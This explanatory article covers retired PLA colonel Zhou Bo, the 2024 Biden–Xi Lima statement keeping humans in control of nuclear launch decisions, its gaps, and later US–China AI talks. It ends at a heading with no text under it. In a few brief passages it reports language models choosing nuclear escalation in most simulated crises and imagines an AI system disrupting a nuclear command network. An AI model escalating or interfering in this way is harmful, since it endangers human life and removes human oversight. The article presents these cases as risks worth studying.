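# Zhou Bo on keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons decisions as AI advances

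## Who is Zhou Bo, and what did Biden and Xi agree in Lima?

Zhou Bo is a retired senior colonel of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, and a senior fellow at Tsinghua University in Beijing. In an April 2024 interview with the South China Morning Post, he argued that China and the United States must keep artificial intelligence out of key military areas, including nuclear weapons, and that their armed forces need to talk to each other. The Center for International Security and Strategy's *China Forum Expert Zhou Bo Talks to SCMP* summarizes the interview.

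On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Peru, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed a narrower principle, that human beings should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement is a political declaration, not a treaty, and its nuclear part is a single sentence.

### Zhou's career and standing

Zhou joined the PLA in 1979 and served first in the air force's regional command in Guangzhou, in southern China. From 1993 he worked on the Defence Ministry's relations with foreign armed forces. He was a staff officer in its Foreign Affairs Office, then deputy head of the bureau for West Asia and Africa and of the general planning bureau. He also served as defence attaché in Namibia and headed a security cooperation centre in the ministry's international military cooperation office. He retired in 2020, according to the interview *‘America is going down’* (2025).

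Since then he has become one of the most visible Chinese voices on defence in the Western press. According to his university profile, the Center for International Security and Strategy's *ZHOU Bo*, he has written more than 180 essays and opinion pieces for outlets including Foreign Affairs, the New York Times, the Financial Times, the South China Morning Post and China Daily. In 2025 the London publisher Hurst published his book *Should the World Fear China?*, which collects 102 pieces from 2013 to 2024. He explains in the introduction, excerpted in Pekingnology's *Zhou Bo on Should the World Fear China?*, that the title comes from the first question the German newspaper Die Zeit asked him in a 2023 interview.

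Zhou has first-hand experience of military diplomacy and once led a Chinese delegation to the Pentagon for talks on the South China Sea. He has kept ties to the PLA since leaving the military. According to the Tsinghua profile, he speaks as a PLA delegate at the Munich Security Conference and the Shangri-La Dialogue, the annual defence conference in Singapore, and supervises foreign officers at the PLA's National Defense University. The South China Morning Post's *US actions could raise risk of war over Taiwan* introduced him as an honorary fellow of a centre at the PLA's Academy of Military Science.

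But he does not speak for the government, and there are limits to what he can know. The profile lists no post in weapons development or in the Rocket Force, the service that operates China's land-based nuclear missiles. When The Wire China asked him in 2025 why so many senior PLA officers were losing their posts, he said he knew only what he read in the reports. In the same interview he suggested that China enlarge its nuclear arsenal, though not to parity, until the United States gave up the idea that it could win a nuclear war. An official spokesman would be unlikely to say this, because China's 2019 defence white paper, excerpted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), commits the country to keeping its nuclear capability at the minimum its security requires and to staying out of arms races. Zhou and the government agree on other points,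 including no first use. His statements are best read as the opinions of an informed former insider, which may not match what Chinese planners think.

### From detection to launch

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the network of people, sensors, computers and communication links through which a state detects an attack, decides on a response and sends orders to its nuclear forces.

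Suppose one state fires missiles at another. Satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines, and radars on the ground later pick up the missiles themselves. Officers and computers then assess whether the attack is real, how large it is, where it came from and where it will land. The national leader, with whatever advice there is time for, decides whether to use nuclear weapons. If the leader decides to use them, a coded order goes to submarines, missile bases or bombers, where the crews can check that it is authentic before they launch.

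So there are five stages: detect, assess, decide, transmit, launch. The Lima agreement covers the third.

Militaries could use AI at any of these stages. The use they discuss most is decision support, software that sorts data, assesses threats or suggests options for a human who then decides. This software operates mostly in the second stage, before the leader has anything to decide.

A missile takes only about half an hour to fly between continents, and less from a submarine close to shore. A state that plans to launch on warning, meaning to fire when its sensors indicate an incoming attack but before anything has landed, must complete the whole sequence in that time. It can wait to see whether the warning was true if it relies instead on a second strike, which is retaliation by forces that have survived the attack.

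No first use is a different commitment, a pledge to use nuclear weapons only in retaliation. China's official version applies "at any time and under any circumstances". The pledge does not by itself determine how long a government would wait before concluding that the other side had started a nuclear war.

### The road to Lima

The United States had been promoting human control of nuclear weapons for some time before China accepted any version of it. In February 2023, at a conference in The Hague, the State Department published a declaration on military AI. It proposed that states keep human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say* quoted this passage at the time. The wording covers much more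 than the decision itself, since "informing" includes the assessment of an attack and "executing" includes the transmission of orders and the launch.

Biden and Xi met that November at Woodside, near San Francisco, and agreed that their governments would work together on AI safety and risk. They reached no agreement on AI and nuclear weapons. U.S. and Chinese officials resumed discussions on nuclear weapons in January 2024, and on 26 April, in Beijing, Secretary of State Antony Blinken and Foreign Minister Wang Yi agreed to hold the first bilateral talks on AI within weeks.

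On 2 May, three days after Zhou's interview with the South China Morning Post, an American official made the nuclear request in public. Paul Dean, of the State Department's arms control bureau, told reporters that an American decision to use nuclear weapons "would only be made by a human being". He said Washington had made this commitment publicly with Britain and France and would welcome a similar statement from China and Russia. The U.S. State Department's *Digital Press Briefing with Paul Dean* (2024) records his remarks. Dean did not name the document he had in mind, but it was probably *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a working paper by France, the United Kingdom and the United States for a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. China's defence ministry did not immediately respond, Torode reported for Reuters in *US official urges China,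 Russia to declare only humans, not AI, control* (2024).

The AI talks took place in Geneva on 14 May and produced no joint statement. In July, China suspended its arms control talks with Washington to protest American arms sales to Taiwan.

In September 2024 South Korea hosted the second summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, a series of conferences that had begun in The Hague the year before. The summit's "Blueprint for Action" included a clause on maintaining human control and involvement for all actions concerning the use of nuclear weapons. The blueprint was not legally binding, but China did not sign it, Fortune (2024) reported. According to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit*, 61 countries endorsed the blueprint and 30 of those present did not. Russia was absent because the organisers had not invited it. China had,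 however, endorsed the milder "call to action" from the first summit, according to DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use*.

China's refusal in Seoul does not necessarily mean it opposed human control of nuclear weapons. The blueprint covered military AI as a whole, and China could have objected to other parts of it or to the forum. Two months later, Xi accepted a shorter, narrower sentence on nuclear weapons. This is consistent with a Chinese preference for a statement limited to the decision to use them, but does not prove it.

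### What the two governments published

After the Lima meeting, each government issued its own account, known as a readout. The two sides signed no joint text, so the agreement consists of what the readouts have in common.

According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), both presidents affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The sentence before this is about AI risks and international cooperation in general. According to the sentence after it, both leaders stressed that they should weigh the potential risks of military AI and develop the technology "in a prudent and responsible manner".

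The first Chinese readout in English, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), has the same nuclear wording as the American text, except that the presidents "stressed" the need rather than "affirmed" it. It mentions neither the risks of AI systems nor AI in the military field. Later the same day, the ministry's spokesperson released *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which covers both points in language close to the American text. The two governments put substantially the same commitments on record, even if Beijing gave the one on military AI less prominence.

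The Chinese-language readout, which the newspaper Nanhai Today published as *习近平同美国总统拜登在利马举行会晤* (2024), is slightly more ambiguous. Grammatically, it could mean either that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons or that the two sides should uphold the decision that humans control their use. Humans are in control under both readings, and the official English version uses the first.

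In both governments' English readouts, the sentence on nuclear weapons does not mention AI, and the link comes from the sentences around it. Chinese state news agency Xinhua's report *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024) made the link explicit by referring to human control "instead of AI".

The Public's Radio (2024), carrying a report from Lima, described this as the first time China had made such a statement. The United States had already taken the same position. Dean had stated it in May, and the Biden administration had written its own prohibition into a national security memorandum in October, as GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* noted.

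Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, explained the agreement's purpose to reporters that evening, according to the White House transcript, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). Asked how imminent the threat was, Sullivan replied that he was not suggesting anyone was about to hand control of nuclear weapons to AI, and that he saw no imminent risk of it. He was worried about a "long-term strategic risk" that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on anything in either field. He said human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons was a straightforward proposition and therefore a good place to start.

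By this account, the agreement stopped nothing that either side was known to be planning. Its value was as a starting point for later talks, though Sullivan would not predict that any would follow. When a reporter reminded him of Seoul and asked whether Beijing's position had changed, he said only that the two sides now had an agreement they had not had at Woodside. Another reporter asked if he had any assurance that Donald Trump, due to take office in January, would carry it out. "No, obviously not," he answered. Unlike a treaty, which would have bound Biden's successor under international law, a declaration of this kind lasts only as long as the governments choose to honour it.

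### What the sentence leaves out

Neither government defined its terms. "Human control" could describe a president who questions advisers and looks at the raw evidence, or one who has two minutes to approve the option at the top of a screen. "Decision" is also ambiguous. If a leader orders a system in peacetime to fire automatically once an attack has destroyed the capital, a human has in one sense made the decision, though long before the launch. It is unclear whether the Lima agreement permits this.

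The agreement also has no means of verification. The readouts provide for no inspections, exchange of information or complaints procedure. Checking would be hard in any case, because satellite images can show the number of missile silos but not what software a command centre runs or how much its officers rely on it.

The largest gap is in the other four stages of NC3. A state could use AI to detect launches, judge whether they are real, rank the possible responses and route the orders, and still comply with the Lima sentence so long as a person decided whether to use nuclear weapons. The separate line on prudence in military AI applies to these uses but is too general to forbid any of them. These uses are under discussion in China as elsewhere. In a policy brief on Chinese perspectives, Yuan (2026) reviews Chinese interest in military AI, from NC3 to decision-making and autonomous nuclear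 weapons systems.

The danger in the earlier stages is that the human bases the decision on the machine's output. In his May 2024 briefing, Dean spoke of training people to resist automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer over one's own judgement. He was discussing military AI in general, but the problem would be worst in a nuclear alert, when there is little time to check.

An AI system could also start a crisis without having any role in the decision to launch. American and Chinese security experts raised this case in a September 2026 proposal, which builds on the Lima principle, according to The News International's *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (2026). AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes their scenario, in which an AI system interferes with a nuclear command network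 and leaves Washington or Beijing with minutes to work out whether the other government has attacked. Both presidents could keep full control over their own nuclear decisions and still have very little reliable information on which to base them.

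## Why does Zhou Bo want humans to decide, and how does he read the Lima agreement?

Zhou has called on China and the United States to keep AI out of nuclear weapons, but he has explained his reasons only briefly and does not appear to have published anything about the Lima agreement. His only known remark linking AI and nuclear weapons dates from April 2024, more than six months before Biden and Xi met in Peru. Some arguments in his other writing bear on human control, but he makes them about war and deterrence in general, without mentioning AI.

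### His reasons

Zhou made the April 2024 remark while discussing how well Russia's economy and army had held up during the war in Ukraine. According to the Center for International Security and Strategy, he took this as a reminder that warfare had changed significantly. He said AI could play a key role in future conflicts, then called for keeping it out of nuclear weapons.

This argument is missing a step. A general who expects AI to matter in war could just as well conclude that nuclear forces should adopt it quickly. Zhou's conclusion also requires the premise that machines make mistakes nobody can correct in time, or that neither side could trust the other's automated forces. The summary includes no such premise.

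Zhou's conclusion is also broader than the sentence in the Lima agreement. Taken literally, his conclusion would rule out software that assesses a warning as well as software that decides whether to launch. But it is one line in a summary of a long interview, and he may have meant only the launch decision.

Zhou made a more general case for restraint in a London interview, published as The Wire China's *Zhou Bo on Whether We Should Fear China* (2025). He said a government should exercise "maximum caution" in using force, because it can kill people for a reason that later proves wrong and cannot bring them back. His examples were Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan. He then turned directly to no first use, without mentioning machines. His argument supports human control only if people are more likely than software to notice that the reason for attacking is wrong. His examples make that hard to assume,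 since human leaders started all three wars and had years to reconsider them.

Zhou (2024) also argued in *The U.S. and China Can Lead the Way on Nuclear Threat Reduction* that a state that attacks a nuclear power cannot control the scale of the retaliation, and that the exchange could grow into a full nuclear war that no one wants. He was criticizing the strategy, often attributed to Russia, of escalating early to frighten an opponent into stopping. If he is right, no one can control the outcome after the first launch, which is a good reason to take great care over who decides to launch. He does not discuss whether a machine could ever make that decision.

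In a July 2026 column for the South China Morning Post, Zhou gave several reasons why Russia has not used nuclear weapons in Ukraine. Fallout from the Donbas could drift back over Russia, and Russia would be bombing land it claims as its own. The fighting is too dispersed to offer many good targets. Russia would also damage its partnerships with China, India and Brazil. Several of these considerations are political, and no early-warning sensor measures them, but Zhou draws no conclusion about AI from them.

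### What he has said about Lima

Zhou has not brought up the agreement on several occasions when he could have. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2025, Deutsche Welle asked him why China was expanding its nuclear forces so fast and whether it would be open to Trump's idea of arms control talks. He defended the expansion, did not answer the question about talks, and did not mention Lima or AI. He also did not mention the agreement in the London interview or the July 2026 column.

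Zhou came closest to addressing the Lima agreement in 2026, at a Tsinghua lecture by Robin Geiss, the director of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research. Geiss said countries broadly agreed that nuclear command and control should stay outside the reach of AI. According to Yang in *‘Machine warfare is coming’*, Zhou said that China and the United States, as the dominant AI powers, should lead the rule-making and not wait for Europe. His remark suggests that he wants more rules than now exist, but it doesn't show what he thinks of the one agreed in Lima.

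A text from the Center for International Security and Strategy, where Zhou works, calls the Lima agreement an important consensus that "drew a clear red line" on the military use of AI. It paraphrases the principle as always keeping nuclear weapons under human control, which is broader than human control over the decision to use them. These words are not Zhou's, and he has no known position on what the agreement achieved or lacks.

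He has, however, assessed an older declaration of the same type. In June 1998, after India and Pakistan had tested nuclear weapons, China and the United States declared that they would not target each other with theirs. In his 2024 essay, Zhou calls this declaration largely symbolic and unverifiable, but he credits it with easing tensions and leading to a similar statement by five nuclear powers in May 2000. Zhou (2022) defended such pledges more strongly in *World needs ‘no first use’ pledge by US, Nato and Russia*, writing that a symbolic pledge is still worth having if it makes nuclear-armed states "morally responsible for the security of others". He may see the Lima agreement the same way, but he has not said so.

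### The false alarm of September 1983

The best evidence for human control comes from cases where the equipment was wrong. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at Serpukhov-15, a bunker south of Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites. The computer showed that the United States had launched a missile, then four more, and rated the warning highly reliable. Petrov had minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. Three weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people, and relations with Washington were very bad.

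Petrov reported a malfunction. He later explained that a real American attack would have begun with far more than five missiles, that he distrusted the new system, and that ground radars had picked up nothing. But the radars could not see a missile until it rose above the horizon, so the lack of a detection proved little at first, and he later put the odds that the alarm was false at about even. Investigators traced the alarm to sunlight reflecting off high clouds, which the satellites' sensors had registered as rocket flames.

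Even a reliable sensor is not enough to establish that an attack is real. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system detects 99 per cent of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. If the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million, false alarms are about a hundred times as common as real ones, so an alarm is about 99 per cent likely to be false. If a crisis raises the chance of an attack to one in a thousand, the same alarm is about 91 per cent likely to be real. Whether an alarm is likely to be real therefore depends heavily on how likely an attack was before it sounded, which is a political judgement that the sensor cannot supply.

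Petrov used his judgement and distrusted the equipment. But human judgement could also have made things worse. An officer convinced that Washington was about to attack would have had good reason to believe the warning on the screen.

The Petrov case has other limits. A mistaken report from Petrov would not have caused a launch by itself, since the commanders above him would have had to believe it too. Programmers could also have given a machine the rule that five missiles are not a first strike. But they would find it harder to program the suspicion that a system is failing in a way its designers did not foresee. Engineers also cannot train software on records of nuclear attacks between nuclear powers, because there have been none.

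Petrov's job was to assess the warning, and he had no authority over the launch. A government could replace him with software, leave the final decision to its leader and still honour the Lima agreement. His case is a better argument for the broader American wording of 2023, or for Zhou's of April 2024, than for the sentence Biden and Xi accepted.

Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* uses several Cold War cases in a thought experiment about what might have happened if AI had existed and governments had trusted it to decide whether to launch. But the thought experiment gives the AI authority to launch, which Petrov never had. The article calls the Lima commitment an "excellent policy decision". Brookings has a stake in that judgment, because it and Zhou's centre at Tsinghua convened the five years of unofficial talks that the article credits with laying the groundwork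 for the commitment.

Zhou does not cite the Petrov incident or any other false alarm in his nuclear columns of April 2022, August 2024 and July 2026. The accidents he worries about are collisions between ships or aircraft, especially in the South China Sea. In the July 2026 column, he treats early warning as a reassurance because it would let NATO detect Russian preparations to deploy nuclear weapons, but he does not consider that a warning might be wrong.

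### Approving what the software presents

Under the Lima agreement, a leader can keep the final say and still do little more than approve the option that software ranks first. Researchers are familiar with this problem. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) lists risks that studies of AI in the nuclear domain raise. They include the "sidestepping of human firebreaks to escalation" (firebreaks are points at which a person could stop a conflict from growing), miscalculation by machines, accidents and the speed of AI-enabled warfare.

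In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired American lieutenant general, writes that there is growing international agreement that AI must never "supplant human judgment" in authorizing or executing a nuclear launch, and cites Lima as evidence. But the Lima text refers to a "decision", not to judgement, and does not mention execution. A person can make a decision without exercising judgement, for example by approving the first item on a list.

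The best reply is that leaders have depended on machines for warning since the early Cold War. No president can see a missile launch in person, and Petrov's computer was a crude form of decision support. Better software might catch false alarms that a tired crew would miss, for instance by comparing satellite and radar data more quickly. A human who makes the final decision can also still refuse or wait, which a fully automatic system would not allow. So the human decision is worth protecting even when the information behind it is poor.

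This is a good defence of the principle, but the value of the Lima agreement then depends on arrangements it does not cover. A human check is worth much more if the leader has some evidence unfiltered by the software and time to examine it. Zhou has not discussed decision support. A complete ban on AI in nuclear weapons, which is the literal meaning of his 2024 remark, would answer the objection, but both countries would lose whatever help AI could give in recognizing false alarms.

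### A danger that no government intends

Critics also doubt that anyone would hand over the launch decision to AI. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that researchers and policymakers are fixated on this fear and neglect more realistic threats. The commentary cites a King's College London study in which large language models resorted to nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of simulated crises. Although this result is a good reason not to put such models in charge, it isn't evidence that any government plans to do so.

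Leaders have little obvious motive to give AI the most important decision they could face. Sullivan said in Lima that he saw no imminent risk of their doing so. CEPA's *China, the US and Averting Nuclear Gotterdammerung* pointed out that a US Defense Intelligence Agency report on nuclear threats, published the month before the Lima meeting, did not mention AI in its pages on China. If nobody wanted to delegate the decision, the two presidents gave up nothing by agreeing that humans should make it.

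Soviet history makes delegation seem more plausible. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system for retaliating after an American strike had killed the country's leaders. The leadership could activate it in a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions and the system lost contact with the high command, authority to launch the remaining missiles passed to a small crew in a bunker. Soviet designers considered a version without the crew but rejected it. It was rational to consider one, because a state that expects to lose its leaders in the first minutes of a war needs some way to retaliate without them. Better AI could make a fully automatic version more tempting, and governments will find it easier to rule one out before they have built it.

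The agreement's American negotiators also valued it as a beginning. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, concedes that it may sound like "diplomatic low-hanging fruit", but describes it as the two presidents' first substantive joint statement on the national-security risks of AI. Defending the agreement as a beginning becomes harder the longer the two governments go without taking a second step. Zhou's 2022 argument that symbolic pledges create moral responsibility would also apply to the agreement, though he was writing about targeting.

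### Finding the missiles

Even with no role in the command system, AI could make nuclear war more likely by helping one country find another's missiles. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a New York Times review of more than 100 Chinese studies found that military researchers fear American AI could do this to China. Their reasoning is easy to follow, but the studies do not establish what China's leaders believe or what the United States can actually do.

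Some of China's missiles are carried on trucks and survive by moving and hiding. Satellites collect far more images than analysts can examine. Software that searches images, radar data and intercepted signals together could find a launcher soon after it leaves its shelter, while there is still time to strike it.

Small improvements in tracking can matter a great deal. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a country has 100 mobile launchers and its opponent has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average ten survive, and the chance that none survives is about one in 38,000. If better tracking raises the opponent's chance of destroying each launcher to 99 per cent, the chance that none survives is about 37 per cent. Decoys, tunnels and submarines would improve the defender's odds, but its planners could not be sure how much.

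A government that doubts its missiles would survive an attack has a strong incentive to launch on warning. Its leader would then have minutes to decide, rather than the hours or days a second strike might have allowed, and a false alarm like the one in 1983 would be far more dangerous. Officers would also rely more on decision support, because they could not assess an attack quickly enough without it. A human would still make the launch decision, so no one would violate the Lima agreement.

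This objection affects Zhou's position more directly than the others do. In a 2024 column for the South China Morning Post, according to an editor's note to the Chinese version, he wrote that China can advocate no first use only if it has a sufficient deterrent and an assured ability to strike back. If AI put that ability in doubt, it would undermine his basis for defending the policy. He has not said whether he thinks AI could do so.

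A defender of the Lima agreement can reply that missile tracking makes human control more important, because a state that launches on warning has the most to lose if a machine acts on a false alarm. Tracking also need not lead China to launch on warning, since it could instead hide its missiles better or build more of them, as Zhou has recommended for other reasons. However, the Pentagon has said for several years in its annual reports on the Chinese military that China is working towards an ability to launch on warning, supported by satellites and radars. If those reports are right, China is already developing a launch option that would leave its leaders less time to decide.

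## What further US–China steps has Zhou Bo proposed or doubted?

Zhou's main further proposal is a no-first-use pledge between China and the United States. He argued for it in August 2024, three months before the Lima meeting, in an essay on nuclear threat reduction that does not mention AI. He has said much less about rules for military AI, and his remarks do not amount to a plan.

### A pledge about use instead of numbers

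Zhou thinks a ban on nuclear weapons is out of reach for now, because no nuclear-armed state has signed the 2017 treaty that would prohibit them. He considers cuts "very hard, if not impossible" to obtain while the major powers compete. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, then the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, and the United States stopped sharing data under it. Because he expects no agreement on the size of arsenals, Zhou concludes that governments should try to agree on when they may use nuclear weapons.

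Zhou thinks the easiest way to spread no-first-use pledges is to start in Asia. China and Russia have already promised not to use nuclear weapons first against each other, and he suggests that China and the United States do the same. The American example might then help persuade the Europeans. He thinks Washington would give up little by making the pledge. The Biden administration's 2022 nuclear policy reserved these weapons for "extreme circumstances", and Zhou finds it hard to imagine an interest so vital that defending it would require using them first.

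America's allies might object to a no-first-use pledge. Zhou responds that nobody would dare to launch a nuclear strike on a US ally, but Washington could still retaliate for such a strike under the pledge. Washington would give up the threat to use nuclear weapons against an overwhelming conventional attack, and some allies near China or Russia count on that threat.

Zhou calls Russia "the real challenge". The Soviet Union adopted no first use in 1982, and Russia dropped it in 1993, probably to compensate for its weak armed forces, he says. He suggests that NATO first make a one-sided pledge to Russia as a gesture of goodwill, then offer to stop admitting new members if Moscow adopts no first use. The trade would be uneven because nobody could see whether Russia had changed its war plans, whereas any NATO expansion would be public. Zhou also concedes that Russia's nuclear threats have partly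 worked in Ukraine by limiting NATO's involvement, which gives Moscow a reason to keep making them.

No first use limits the circumstances in which a state may use nuclear weapons, while human control limits who may decide to use them. The two commitments could reinforce each other, though Zhou does not draw this connection. If Washington and Beijing each believed the other's no-first-use pledge, they would think a surprise attack less likely and would be quicker to suspect a false alarm. This benefit would disappear if either side doubted the other's pledge.

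### The precedents, and whether anyone can check a pledge

Zhou cites the US–China de-targeting declaration of June 1998 and the five-power statement that followed in May 2000 as evidence that rival nuclear powers can make such promises. He also cites the January 2022 statement in which the same five powers agreed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". China and Russia repeated this line when Xi visited Moscow in 2023. Zhou asks what is stopping the five governments from pledging no first use if they believe it.

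The 2022 statement is a weak precedent. Russia invaded Ukraine a month later, and Zhou himself writes that Vladimir Putin has repeatedly hinted at a willingness to use nuclear weapons. Such hints do not contradict the statement, which does not mention threats.

Zhou admits that nobody could verify the 1998 declaration. A missile's target is computer data that crews can restore within minutes, and satellites cannot detect whether they have.

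This declaration has a lot in common with the Lima agreement, though Zhou has not compared them. Both are political statements by leaders, neither provides for inspections, and both concern software that outsiders cannot see. The differences mostly favour the Lima agreement. De-targeting covers how missiles are set in peacetime and stops mattering once a leader orders an attack, which is when human control matters most. Automating a launch decision would also take years of engineering, so a government could not abandon human control as quickly as a crew can retarget a missile. The work would involve many people, and foreign intelligence might hear of it.

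The 1998 declaration led to a five-power statement within two years. A similar five-power statement on human control would depend mainly on Russia, because France, Britain and the United States published their commitment in 2022 and China accepted the principle in Lima.

A no-first-use pledge also can't be verified directly, because it is a promise about a future decision, but how a country deploys its forces offers some evidence. A country that stores its warheads away from its missiles needs time to prepare a first strike, and satellites may detect the preparations. China kept most of its warheads in storage for decades, but Zhou's essay acknowledges that China may now be placing a small number on missiles in peacetime. This would not break the pledge, but would make it harder for outsiders to believe.

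Zhou writes that American scholars have long argued over whether Beijing would keep its no-first-use pledge in an extreme situation, such as a war over Taiwan that it was losing by conventional means. He replies that China is now stronger and therefore better able to keep its promise, and that it has never spoken of using nuclear weapons against the people of Taiwan. He also cites semi-official talks in Shanghai in March 2024, at which the Chinese delegation said it was absolutely convinced that China could win a conventional fight over the island.

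This reply explains why China does not expect to need nuclear weapons, but not what China would do if that expectation proved wrong, which is the sceptics' concern.

### More weapons, same pledge

In his June 2025 interview with The Wire China, Zhou advised China to build more nuclear weapons and keep its no-first-use pledge, and called these "two separate issues". He said the United States had been losing war games against China, and that some Americans had called for nuclear strikes in the Taiwan Strait because they no longer had conventional superiority. He therefore wanted China to have an arsenal large enough to end that thinking, though short of parity.

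The two halves of this advice can be compatible, because a country that promises not to strike first needs weapons that survive a first strike. In the earlier example, better tracking gave an opponent a 37 per cent chance of destroying all 100 mobile launchers. Having 300 launchers would cut that chance to about 5 per cent and reduce the pressure to launch on warning.

The objection is that American planners can count China's missiles but cannot be sure what they are for, because missiles built for retaliation can also strike first. Zhou's 2024 essay cites estimates that China had 500 warheads in January 2024 and will likely have 1,500 by 2035. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, writes that the United States, China and Russia are all upgrading their arsenals to address perceived gaps in deterrence, and warns of a more dangerous era without new restraints. If Washington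 responded to China's buildup with more warheads or better tracking, China could lose much of the security it had gained and the rivalry would worsen.

Zhou judges how many weapons would be enough by what Americans believe about winning a nuclear war, and he gives no number. Beijing cannot measure that belief, so a cautious planner could always ask for more. Zhou also said that reductions are impossible now because countries are "not starting at the same level". Since he does not want China to reach parity either, the United States and Russia would presumably have to cut first, though he does not say so.

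His account of the military balance creates another problem for his main proposal. In that account, the United States is losing its conventional advantage near Taiwan, which makes no first use easier for China. But if Russia gave up no first use because its conventional forces were weak, the United States has a similar reason to refuse the pledge.

### Encounters at sea

Zhou is more pessimistic about preventing accidents between the two armed forces. In the same interview, he called the South China Sea more dangerous than Taiwan because a collision there could start a crisis that neither side wanted. He said an accident is very unlikely to trigger a crisis over Taiwan because everyone watches every move there so closely.

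Zhou said of the South China Sea, "I don't know how to resolve this issue." He recalled leading a Chinese delegation to the Pentagon many years earlier, where the two sides could not agree on how international maritime law applied to them. The United States regards its patrols near the disputed islands as lawful navigation, while China regards them as a challenge to its sovereignty. In 2014 the two defence ministries agreed on some rules about keeping a safe distance. Such rules can reduce the risk of a collision, but they don't settle whether the American ships have a right to be there.

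Zhou was talking about ships and aircraft and did not extend the point to AI. He had called in April 2024 for the two armed forces to talk, so his point should not be read as opposition to crisis communication.

### Geiss's moratorium

Zhou engaged most closely with a specific proposal on military AI on 30 June 2026, at the Tsinghua lecture by the UN's Robin Geiss. Geiss thought a global convention on military AI was unrealistic for now. According to Yang, he suggested a moratorium on crossing critical technical thresholds, which scientists would define, and said he wished the United States and China would take up the issue.

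Zhou reportedly said at the event that the two countries should lead the rule-making, which doesn't show whether he supports the moratorium. The remark matches the order he proposed for no first use, in which Washington and Beijing would agree first and the Europeans would follow.

A moratorium would be difficult to police. Governments can check a halt to nuclear testing because instruments around the world pick up the shock waves from an underground explosion, but an AI system that crosses a threshold inside a military laboratory produces no such signal. Tsinghua CISS's *Dr. Robin Geiss Delivers Lecture at Tsinghua Global Vision Lecture* (2026) lists verification among the topics Geiss discussed with the audience, but mentions Zhou only as the person who presented Geiss with a plaque.

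### What Trump and Xi have agreed

By the May 2026 summit in Beijing, a year and a half after the Lima agreement, little further cooperation had followed it, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*. At the summit, Trump and Xi agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026).

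Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng held talks in New York in September, and China's commerce ministry said afterwards that the countries had held their first dialogue on AI, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. It was the first of the new series, although officials had already met in Geneva in May 2024. Bessent said the United States had proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

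Xi then made a state visit to Washington, during which the two sides formally established the dialogue, scheduled another round for November and agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Trump's public message was less enthusiastic: before meeting Xi, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same way.

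It is unclear whether the November round took place as a separate meeting. On 10 November Bessent said that Trump and Xi's next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert. It is also unclear whether the channel covers military systems. The officials running the September talks handle finance and trade, and Bessent has described the channel as a way to warn of serious incidents involving AI models.

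The two governments do not appear to have jointly reaffirmed the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons since Trump returned to office. They came closest in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Bessent said the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" and that humans should always be involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

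This goes further than Lima because it covers every major military action, not only the use of nuclear weapons. But it is also weaker, since a person can be "involved" in an operation without controlling it. There is also less evidence of what Xi accepted. In Lima both governments published almost the same words. China's account of Shenzhen, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), includes no military or nuclear commitment. It says only that Xi called on both countries to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Neither side has explained how the agreement will work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

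China's defence ministry had taken a similar position on its own in March, when a spokesman said that all weapon systems using AI must be under human control, according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). Zhou does not appear to have commented on that statement or on the Shenzhen meeting. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

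### The proposals by Sisson and Jiang

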